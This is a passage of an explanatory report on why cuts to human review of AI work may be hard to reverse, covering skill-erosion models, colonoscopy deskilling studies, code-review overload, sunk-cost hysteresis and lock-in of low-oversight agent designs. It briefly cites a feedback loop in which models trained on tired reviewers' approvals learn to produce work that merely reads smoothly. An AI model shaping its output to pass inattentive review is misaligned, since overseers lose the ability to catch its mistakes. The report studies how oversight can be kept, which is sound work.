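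A gap in training takes longer to show. Suppose reviewers need five years of training and a tenth of them leave each year. Suppose also that a company that used to replace them hires no juniors for three years. People already in training keep the team at full strength until year five. The team then shrinks for three years, to 73% of its former size, even if the company resumes hiring juniors in year three.

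### Why people return later than they left

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who all do the same task, either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill s, which lies between 0 and 1. Work done with AI is worth b, whatever the person's skill. Practice raises skill towards 1 at rate λ(1 − s), and reliance on AI lowers it towards 0 at rate λs. Occasionally, each person observes someone else chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that person's way of working the more that person's work is worth.

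The ratio ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people switch between the two ways of working. At ρ = 0.4, the paper's main setting, skills take about five weeks to adjust if people reconsider their choice once a week.

In a group of experts, everyone earns 1. Someone who tries AI earns b, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1.

Suppose everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill. A person who goes back to working without AI starts with zero skill and has regained a skill of 1 − e^(−λt) after time t. This holdout earns little at first and may give up at any time. Independent work spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. In the model, this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b.

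That average is easy to work out if earnings have only a weak influence on copying. Holdouts then give up at a constant rate k, and their average skill is λ/(λ + k). Since ρ is λ/k, the group returns to independent work only if

b < ρ/(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.4, this threshold is 0.29. In Lambiotte's main setting, earnings have a stronger influence, and the threshold rises to 0.32 because the least skilled holdouts give up first. When AI-assisted work is worth between 0.32 and 1, the group stays wherever it started. At 0.6, for example, a group of experts will not adopt it, but a group that already depends on it will keep using it.

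The speed at which people lose skill has no effect on the return threshold. By the time everyone depends on AI, their skill is zero whether it took a month or ten years to disappear, and what matters from then on is how fast a holdout relearns. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster erosion instead makes it easier for a group to slide into dependence in the first place:

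| Speed of skill loss compared with relearning | Return threshold | Share of AI users beyond which the group tips, at b = 0.6 | Length of a temporary AI advantage that locks the group in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 0.32 | 71% | 21 |
| Equally fast | 0.32 | 59% | 16 |
| Twice as fast | 0.32 | 48% | 13 |

For the last column, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. The lengths are in weeks if people reconsider weekly, so an advantage of about four months can be enough. A price war between AI suppliers could easily last that long. In these simulations, people also try one of the two ways of working at random 2% of the time, which narrows the range in which history matters to between 0.48 and 0.82.

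Average skill does not determine whether a group recovers from dependence on AI. Lambiotte compared groups in which 70% of people used AI and the mean skill was 0.6, and some returned to independent work while others became fully dependent. Skill in someone still working alone helped a group return about three times as much as skill in an AI user, which was fading. If the same is true of review, a company with many former experts may be less able to restore oversight than one with a few people who never stopped reviewing.

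### A brake on adoption

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, studied a similar model in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes more alike. This loss of value discourages further adoption. In a simplified version where everyone has the average skill, the group jumps to high adoption once AI's basic benefit reaches about 0.925, and returns to low adoption only when the benefit falls to about 0.325.

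The gap becomes much smaller when the model tracks each person's skill. With ρ around 1, the two jumps come at about 0.96 and 0.79. People who still work alone are more skilled than average, so their work stays attractive even after most of the group has lost its skill. With the same amount of crowding, the gap closes once ρ reaches about 2.8, but the population becomes divided, with some people keeping nearly all their skill and others losing nearly all of it.

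Frigerio and colleagues also find that making AI output more varied weakens the brake, which makes widespread adoption harder to reverse. Human oversight would have a similar brake if checked work became more valuable as it became rarer. Customers might pay extra for checked work, but they would need a way to tell that a person had checked it.

### Capacity that does not rebuild itself

In both of these models, anyone who practises gets better, and a group stays dependent because too few people practise for long enough. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes the stronger assumption that practice achieves little once most of the capacity has gone. The model concerns a worker's or organisation's ability to explore unfamiliar problems, which AI use can reduce by supplying answers straight away. Write z for this capacity, e for the amount of exploration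 people still do, and g and d for the rates of growth and decay. In the version that Battu uses for illustration,

dz/dt = g e z²(1 − z) − d(1 − e)z.

The z² term makes growth very slow when z is small, on the reasoning that an hour of practice teaches more where there are still mentors and established routines.

With the numbers in the paper (g = 4, d = 1), exploration is 0.85 without AI and capacity settles at about 0.95. Full AI use lowers exploration to 0.25, which is too low to sustain any capacity. If AI use then stops, capacity recovers only if it is still above about 0.05. Below that, it keeps falling even though conditions are the same as at the start. Capacity takes a little over five years of full AI use to fall that far, if one unit of time is a year, so a company that noticed the decline after two or three years could still reverse it by using less AI.

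The trap also depends on the assumption that growth is proportional to z². If it were proportional to z, capacity would recover from any level above zero with these numbers. Battu acknowledges that the result needs increasing returns to rebuilding. Increasing returns seem more plausible for a review team than for a single reviewer, since a former expert can usually practise alone, while a new team needs someone to learn from. Reducing AI use does not help a group already in the trap, and the remedy is to rebuild capacity directly through apprenticeships, retraining and protected time for practice.

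### From doing the work to reviewing it

All three models describe people who do a task themselves, with or without AI, so they apply to reviewing only under further assumptions. One is that checking the work takes much the same skill as doing it. This is plausible for a programmer looking for a subtle error in a design, but less so for a clerk comparing an invoice with an order.

Another problem is that people who only review lose the skill. If careful reviewing keeps them in practice, a company that has people check half of its AI's work may keep most of its review capacity, and only a company that cuts checking close to zero risks losing it. Mitchell and colleagues take the opposite view, that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who watch an automated system do less of the thinking needed to catch its mistakes. If they are right, review capacity can decline even at a company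 that never lowers its oversight level.

The models also assume that people copy whoever is doing better now. The holdout in Lambiotte's model gives up because it does badly in the early months, but a company could plan and budget for those months. It would if it expected the benefits of review to last and put enough weight on the future. Companies under heavy pressure from rivals tend to do neither, so competition could stop a company from repairing a loss that it is able to repair.

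Finally, the company must be unable to hire the skill from elsewhere. A company that cuts its reviewers while its rivals keep theirs can recruit from the rivals later. If the whole industry cuts at once, experienced reviewers are easy to find for a while and then become scarce as they retire or change careers. Competition probably adds to the problem most by making companies cut at the same time, which removes the supply of reviewers that any one of them would need to recover.

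### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best evidence on deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and researchers can switch it off to measure how well doctors find adenomas without it. Colonoscopy involves visual checking, so these studies are more relevant to oversight than studies of essay writing.

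Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the software. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

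The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Zhou also points out that the patients differed before and after, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the decline may have happened because doctors were busier, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

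The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they were also using AI. Measuring their work after AI is removed would help show whether oversight can recover. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

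| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline might have disappeared once doctors stopped using the software. They also cite a finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. This would fit a temporary decline, because a habit of looking around less may be easier to correct than a lost skill.

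But the Norwegian trial did not show a skill being lost and then regained. Nobody measured the doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, which may mean they paid it little attention. The trial also can't rule out a moderate lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced group was still learning during its roughly two years in the study, and that improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

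Together, the two studies make it plausible that several months of AI use can weaken unaided performance, and that experts who still do the job regularly recover most of what they lose. They provide little evidence about people who have not done the job for years. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research that implies half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills, which would leave a former reviewer with very little skill after a few years. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though these figures measure concern rather than actual loss.

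### People who learn with AI from the start

AI may prevent beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI does the most harm this way, because people who never learn to reason through a task cannot later judge whether an AI has done it well.

Endoscopy provides some evidence against this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors, some trained with AI detection and some without it. Those trained with it did better on measures of quality. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, and the doctors still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves. An AI that marks a spot on the screen gives a trainee immediate feedback, while an AI agent that writes a whole program gives a junior programmer much less to practise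 on.

Better training would not help a company that has stopped hiring juniors, and the incentives are worst at the hiring stage. A company pays to train a junior now, but the benefit comes years later and may go to a rival that hires the person away. If AI can do the work that once covered a junior's salary, even companies that expect to need reviewers in ten years have a reason to let other companies train them.

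### When output outgrows the reviewers

Oversight can also fall without reviewers leaving or losing their skills, if the work to be reviewed grows faster than the amount of reviewing. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled and the share of pull requests that got a review with a written comment fell by almost half. But the total number of requests roughly tripled, so the firm did about two thirds more commented reviews than before.

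Each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle, and the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that a typical reviewer had little time left for careful review.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, to human oversight of AI agents. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number will vary with the field and with how complex and critical the tasks are.

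To restore the earlier share of commented reviews at its current output, the firm would need to do almost twice as many of them. It could instead produce less, but a company with fast-moving rivals least wants to do that. In the study, the firm did neither and sent more and more code through AI review and automatic approval. The queue for substantive human review never returned to its earlier speed.

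Handing review to AI does not fully solve the problem either. The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* suggest that developers turn to AI for review because they have too much code to check, but its survey does not show that AI review removes this difficulty. One reason may be that AI reviewers create more work, since 89% of developers check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid.

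If the firm stopped using AI, its output would fall and its reviewers could probably cover most of it again, so growth in output is not a ratchet by itself. But the code that nobody had read would remain. Programmers also learn from review what their colleagues have built, so each unread change makes the next one harder to judge. The barrier therefore grows with time, even if every reviewer stays and keeps their skills.

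The decline in human review has gone furthest among the people who rely most on AI agents. In the open-source projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined, the rate of human review for people who run fleets of coding agents dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, compared with about 80% for other contributors. Part of the gap therefore reflects who chooses to work this way, but the drop from about 50% to below 30% came after early 2024.

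### Scheduled practice and other remedies

Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare failure that needs them. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop specific to AI. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the models learn to produce such work, which makes careful review even harder. Retraining the reviewers would not undo what the models had already learned from them.

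Their main remedy for lost skills is regular practice without AI. Reviewers would do the underlying task themselves at set times, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Other proposals aim at attention:

- Reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.
- Managers plant known errors in the AI's work and see who catches them. Someone who misses them takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
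- The people who review do not benefit from approving the work, and the company drops targets that reward them for speed.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test any of this on people who oversee AI agents. The case for unaided practice rests on older research into automation and on the reasonable idea that people keep the skills they use. The Polish study complicates that case. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than most companies would schedule. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, doing almost half the work unaided did not prevent it. But the cause may instead have been a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, in which case the study gives no evidence about whether practice helps.

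Lambiotte's model gives a reason to treat practice and retraining as separate remedies. Practice during AI use slows the loss of skill, which gives a company more time before a temporary cut in oversight becomes hard to reverse. A company whose reviewers have already lost their skills needs good retraining, which speeds up relearning and makes it possible to restore oversight in conditions where it otherwise would not be.

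Two serious objections to this programme are that people may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, and that better tools may let a less skilled reviewer do the same job. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts, and that explanations from an AI can make people trust it too much. They accept that better tools are part of the answer, but report early evidence that users tend to dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so a supplier that adds them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

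Planted errors are the most useful of these ideas for detecting a ratchet early because, unlike a count of approvals, they measure whether reviewers can still catch mistakes. Regular practice without AI is harder to protect. Half a day a week takes a tenth of a reviewer's time and produces nothing a customer would notice, so a company cutting review to keep up with its rivals will be tempted to cut practice first.

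## Sunk investment in automation and the cost of going back

A company that has cut human review may decide not to restore it even if skilled reviewers are available, because both cutting and restoring it cost money. A cost is sunk if the company can't recover it by reversing its decision. Severance pay is sunk, and so is the cost of recruiting and training new reviewers.

Suppose that dismantling a review team costs $1 million, rebuilding it costs $2 million and capital costs the company 10% a year. Let x be the yearly saving from working without reviewers, in millions of dollars. This is the wages and waiting time avoided, minus the losses from mistakes that reviewers would have caught. If x never changes, the saving is worth 10x today, so the company removes review when x is above 0.1. It restores review only when x is below −0.2, because a smaller yearly loss doesn't justify spending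 $2 million to rebuild the team.

Between those two figures, a company's choice depends on whether it still has reviewers, an effect called hysteresis. If working without review loses $0.1 million a year, a company that still has reviewers keeps them, but one that has dismissed them does not replace them.

### Two triggers under uncertainty

In practice x varies as AI improves, wages change and customers become more or less tolerant of errors. The economist Avinash Dixit published the standard model of this situation in 1989. In his model, a firm can pay one fixed cost to start producing and another to stop, while the price of its product fluctuates at random. The firm does best to enter when the price rises to a high threshold and leave when it falls to a lower one.

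Two conditions determine each trigger. When the firm switches, the resulting gain in its value must equal the cost of switching (value matching). A small change in the price must also leave that gain unchanged to a first approximation (smooth pasting), since otherwise the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later.

For example, suppose production costs 1 a year, entry costs 4, exit is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend but a yearly volatility of 10%. If the current price were certain to last, the firm would enter at a price above 1.1 and leave at a price below 1. In Dixit's model, it enters at about 1.47 and leaves at about 0.77.

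The review decision works the same way, except that x can be negative, so it is simpler to let it change by random dollar amounts than by percentages. Write G(x) for how much more the company is worth without review than with it, H for the saving at which it removes review, and L for the level of x at which it restores review. The conditions are

G(H) = 1, G(L) = −2, and G′(H) = G′(L) = 0.

Their solution is a band centred on x = −0.05. Its half-width w satisfies

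w − tanh(aw)/a = 0.15,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a = √0.2/σ, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in x. Without uncertainty, the second term disappears and w is 0.15, which gives the original triggers. As σ grows, the band widens:

| Standard deviation of yearly change in x ($ million) | Saving at which the company removes review | Loss at which it restores review |
|---|---|---|
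| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The band widens because waiting costs little near the old triggers and may prevent an expensive mistake. When the saving is $0.1 million a year, a company that waits a year gives up that amount but avoids $0.1 million in capital costs, so it loses nothing. If the saving then falls, the company has avoided paying $1 million to dismiss people it might have had to replace for $2 million.

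Even small switching costs matter. If both costs were a tenth as large, the band would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03 without uncertainty, but only from 0.71 to 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

This theory fits the observation in Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that firms often wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before they invest, and then put up with operating losses for long periods before they leave. But Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, found that a firm doing research with an unpredictable outcome may abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A company might therefore drop an automation project quickly during development, even if it would hesitate to undo a finished one.

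### Waiting delays the first cut too

In the table, uncertainty raises both triggers by the same amount. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a company whose saving has just reached $0.1 million has an even chance of still having its reviewers nine years later. A company without reviewers whose losses have just reached $0.2 million has the same chance of still having none after nine years. Sunk costs therefore produce hysteresis, but they don't imply that oversight will fall quickly. The band favours low oversight only because rebuilding review costs more than dismantling it.

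If managers expect continued improvements in AI to make working without review more profitable over time, they will remove review sooner and tolerate larger losses before restoring it.

Environmental economists reached a similar conclusion about waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knew what preserving it would be worth. They used the term *quasi-option value* for the benefit of keeping the choice open until more was known.

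Suppose that a company must decide about review in two periods and can never restore it once it is gone. Removing it saves 1 in the first period. In the second, the AI turns out to be reliable or unreliable with equal probability, and working without review then either saves 3 or loses 4. Removing review now is worth

1 + ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = 0.5.

A company that ignores the chance to learn compares this with the zero it would get by keeping review throughout, and removes review. A company that waits can learn whether the AI is reliable and remove review only if it is, which is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. The quasi-option value is the value of keeping review now and deciding later with better information (1.5), minus the value of keeping it now and deciding later on today's expectations (0).

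Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on the irreversible action. Here the tax of 1.5 turns the apparent gain of 0.5 into a loss of 1, so the company should wait. Their analysis also implies that the company should remove review now only if the first-period saving is larger than the probability of the bad outcome times the resulting loss, a product of 2 in this example. The gain from reliable AI doesn't affect this comparison because a company that waits gets it too. If removing review saved 3 in the first period, the company should do it even though it is irreversible.

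Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value is formally equivalent to the option value in investment theory. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work by Traeger that treats the two as distinct but related. Both values measure a gain from learning before committing, and neither is a reason to wait if waiting brings no useful information.

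The same logic applies to restoring review. A company that has just had a bad month with unreviewed AI may reasonably wait to see whether the next model fixes the problem before spending $2 million on reviewers. But waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a company that waits avoids a sunk cost but risks an accident it can't undo. If such an accident could bankrupt the company, it should restore review sooner than the table indicates.

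### How companies learn whether review is needed

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where only development provides the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Such cases strengthen the argument for some development, though perhaps only a little.

A company that uses AI can count how often its reviewers find a serious mistake, and estimate what each mistake would have cost, without removing review. It is harder to learn how much faster the whole business would run without reviewers, or whether customers would notice the difference. A trial on a small part of the work might answer those questions.

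Reviewers provide information about the AI's errors, so a company that removes all of them has less evidence than it had before for deciding whether to bring them back. It will still notice errors that cause obvious failures, but it may miss subtle ones. In the two-trigger model, the company always knows x, so this difference does not arise. A company could recover much of the lost information at modest cost by checking a small random sample of the AI's work.

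Sampling is possible because oversight is a matter of degree. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) points out that some conclusions about quasi-option value need modifying when the choice is how much to do rather than all or nothing. If switching costs rise with each reviewer dismissed, a company can cut a little, learn and decide again. If most of the cost comes from redesigning the whole process, small cuts save little, and the choice is closer to all or nothing.

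### When a rival may move first

A company with rivals may lose an opportunity by waiting, a risk that a lone company doesn't face. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modelled two firms that each choose when to start an irreversible research project. They compete for a patent whose value fluctuates. Once a firm has started, it has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and the first to succeed gets the patent's full value.

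A lone firm would wait until the patent was worth β/(β − 1) times its break-even value. When the patent's value has no trend,

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the interest rate and σ is now the volatility of the patent's value. With r at 10% and σ at 20%, β is 2.79, so the firm waits until the patent is worth 56% more than it needs to break even. With a rival, each firm wants to start just before the other does. In the extreme case, where research succeeds almost as soon as it starts, this fear of pre-emption removes the value of waiting completely and the first firm invests at break-even.

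Weeds also summarises a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which neither firm knows the other's costs. The firms in this model invest somewhere between the break-even point and the point at which a lone firm would invest.

Fear of a rival can also delay investment. Weeds's model can have a second equilibrium, in which both firms wait longer than a lone firm would because each knows that starting would set off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone begins the final sprint. This outcome is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile and when going first brings less of an advantage. It resembles the restraint that retaliation can sustain in the repeated game, except that the rival speeds up because that has become its best choice, not to punish the firm that started first.

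More uncertainty generally makes a lone firm wait longer to invest, but competition weakens this effect. *Investment, uncertainty and pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2010) finds that a lone firm's investment trigger rises without limit as uncertainty grows, while the trigger for the first of two rivals does not. An earlier version, *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005), showed that more uncertainty can even make the first firm invest sooner. This can happen when each firm benefits from the other's investment, because uncertainty may then raise the value of going first more than the value of following.

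Pre-emption matters for a ratchet because it usually leads companies to remove review sooner but not to restore it sooner. Suppose that fear of a rival makes waiting worthless for a company that still has review, and take the original costs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The company then removes review at a saving of about $0.08 million instead of $0.31 million. This is below the $0.10 million trigger under certainty because the company can still restore review if things go badly. The loss at which it restores review rises only from $0.41 million to about $0.42 million.

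This calculation is an extreme case. A company that cuts review mainly to save wages will save just as much even if a rival cuts it first, so it has little reason to hurry. Pre-emption is a bigger threat where the first company to offer a faster product keeps its customers for years. Companies could also race to restore review, for example if few experienced reviewers were available or if the first company to advertise human checking won the most cautious customers.

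### Trying automation before committing to it

A pilot lets a company learn about automation without giving up the option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. The payoff per period is the company's skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's capability. Full deployment costs 2 and starts earning immediately, but the installed system captures only part of the next period's improvement in AI. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but raises the company's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. After piloting or waiting, the company sees how much AI has improved and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

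AI capability starts at 1, and the best choice depends on how much it is likely to improve:

| Expected capability next period | Share of improvement the installed system captures | Value of deploying now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the first row, the company should run a pilot because what it learns is worth 0.223 and the pilot costs 0.12. If what it learned were worth less than 0.12, it should wait. The company therefore has little reason to run a pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but leaves it no better at using the next model.

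The first and third rows show what Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Faster expected progress raises the value of deploying now by 0.114 but the value of a pilot by 0.609, because a system installed today would miss most of the improvement. A company that expects much better AI soon may have good reason to postpone a full commitment. This works against the tilt described earlier, since expected progress favours removing review early only if the company can benefit from that progress without paying for another redesign.

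The model represents competition only as a fixed cost of delay. In the first row, if postponing full deployment costs more than 0.215, the company deploys immediately, even though it expects to lose 0.098 by doing so. The model doesn't include the source of that cost or how rivals respond to each other.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm, chose the numbers for illustration. The model has only two periods and no way to undo a deployment, so it can't show whether a company would reverse one. It also concerns the adoption of AI rather than the removal of review, and a company can deploy AI everywhere and still have people check its work. A comparable pilot for oversight would let AI work unreviewed on a limited set of reversible tasks while the company kept its reviewers working on the rest. If it went badly, the company could restore review without rebuilding a team.

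### Which costs are actually sunk

Each cost of switching affects the two triggers differently. This table applies the two-trigger model again, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and all figures in millions of dollars:

| Cost of dismantling review | Cost of rebuilding it | Saving at which the company removes it | Loss at which the company restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
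| 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The cost of dismantling human review mainly delays the decision to cut it and has little effect on the decision to restore it. It has some effect only because a company that restores review might later want to remove it again, and would then have to pay that cost a second time. Money already spent on automation is therefore a poor reason for refusing to restore review, although managers who approved the spending may find that hard to admit. A law requiring generous severance pay for reviewers would delay the first cut without making review much harder to restore.

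The cost of rebuilding human oversight keeps a company from returning to it. This cost includes recruitment, training and putting a review step back into the workflow, and it grows as the remaining staff lose their skills.

There is little measured evidence on how large these costs are for AI. Tewari lists integration, migration, controls, change management (helping the organisation adapt to new ways of working) and process redesign as sunk deployment costs, but does not estimate their size. Fees for AI that a company can cancel at any time are not sunk, so they belong in the yearly saving x, along with wages.

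A long contract falls in between. If a company owes an AI supplier $0.5 million a year for two more years, and going back means no longer using the AI, the contract adds as much as $1 million to the cost of going back. A year later, it adds at most $0.5 million. This barrier disappears when the contract ends, unlike the loss of a trained team.

Often, though, a company can restore oversight without giving up the AI. If it keeps its coding agents and brings people back to check their work, it still uses the contract, the integration and the migrated data. The costs of these can therefore lock it into automation without locking it into low oversight. Staffing and process design are the costs most likely to block the return of review, and they vary greatly between companies. Anthropic could make permission prompts the default again in Claude Code by changing a setting, whereas a bank that had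 dismissed its payment reviewers and rebuilt its systems to run without pauses would face a cost closer to the $2 million in the example.

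## How low-oversight designs become the standard

A company with trained reviewers and no sunk costs may still drop human checks because of the designs other companies use. If most tools and models are built for agents that run without stopping, and business partners expect such agents, an agent that waits for approval works poorly with them. Economists call this effect *increasing returns to adoption*, where a design becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. It could keep oversight low after the pressure that lowered it has gone.

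### Arthur's model of competing designs

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies that both improve with adoption. Each newcomer takes whichever is worth more at that moment and keeps it for good.

Suppose a high-oversight agent design, which stops at set points for a person's approval, is worth 8 plus 0.1 for every company that has already adopted it. A low-oversight design is worth 5 plus 0.1 per adopter. If m companies have adopted the high-oversight design and n the low-oversight one, a newcomer picks low oversight when

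5 + 0.1n > 8 + 0.1m, or n − m > 30.

When the two designs have the same number of adopters, the high-oversight design is worth 3 more to the next company. But once the low-oversight design leads by more than 30 adopters, every newcomer picks it and its lead keeps growing. After 100 companies have adopted the low-oversight design and none the other, the next company gets 15 from adopting it too. It would get 18 from the high-oversight design if the same 100 had chosen that one.

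If every company valued the designs this way from the start, none would choose low oversight, because 8 is more than 5. Temporary pressure from rivals could give the low-oversight design the head start it needs. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considers this the most common case in practice. People adopt a technology that suits current conditions, and by the time conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. If a price war makes speed so valuable that the first 31 companies choose low oversight, later companies will follow them even after the price war ends. If the price war ends after only 25 companies have chosen low oversight, the next company compares 8 with 7.5 and picks high oversight.

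A lead can also build up by chance if companies want different things. Suppose half of the newcomers are in a hurry and, before any adoption, value low oversight at 8 and high oversight at 5, the reverse of the other half. The lead then wanders at random until one design is more than 30 ahead, which takes 961 adoptions on average, and each design is equally likely to win. If 51% of newcomers are in a hurry, the low-oversight design wins about 78% of the time. At 55%, it wins almost always. A slight, lasting demand for speed matters far more than luck in this example, although Arthur's model is famous for showing that small accidents can decide a market.

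### The keyboard and its critics

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys between 1867 and 1873 to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. By the 1890s, better machines had removed that problem, but the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway. Touch typing had arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

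David attributes the outcome to three conditions. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. David concludes that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, its main rival. In *Path Dependence*, an overview of the debate, Puffert agrees that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, but cites an ergonomics expert who puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. Even so, retraining everyone would probably cost more than it saved.

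In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly that lock-in is a market failure only if people knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but didn't take it. They don't count it as a failure when history leaves people with a standard that is as good as any other, or with one whose faults nobody could have foreseen. They expect failures to be rare because someone can usually profit from fixing them. For example, the owner of the better design can sell it below cost to early adopters and raise the price later.

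Laboratory evidence partly supports them. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's summary of their experiment. In sixty repetitions of a contest between two platforms, players never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. *Platform selection in the lab* replicated this result, but found that coordination failed after a seemingly harmless change to the payoffs. Giving the worse platform an initial monopoly also hurt coordination.

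Puffert's strongest example of harmful lock-in is the small, outdated coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the coal industry and the railways. For AI agents, too, lock-in is more likely where no single company controls the standard.

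### Where increasing returns could come from

The growing use of tools that let agents take actions could favour running them unattended. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. An agent that asks permission first can use the same tools, though, and Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. In the typical coding agent that *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes, asking the user before running a sensitive tool is optional.

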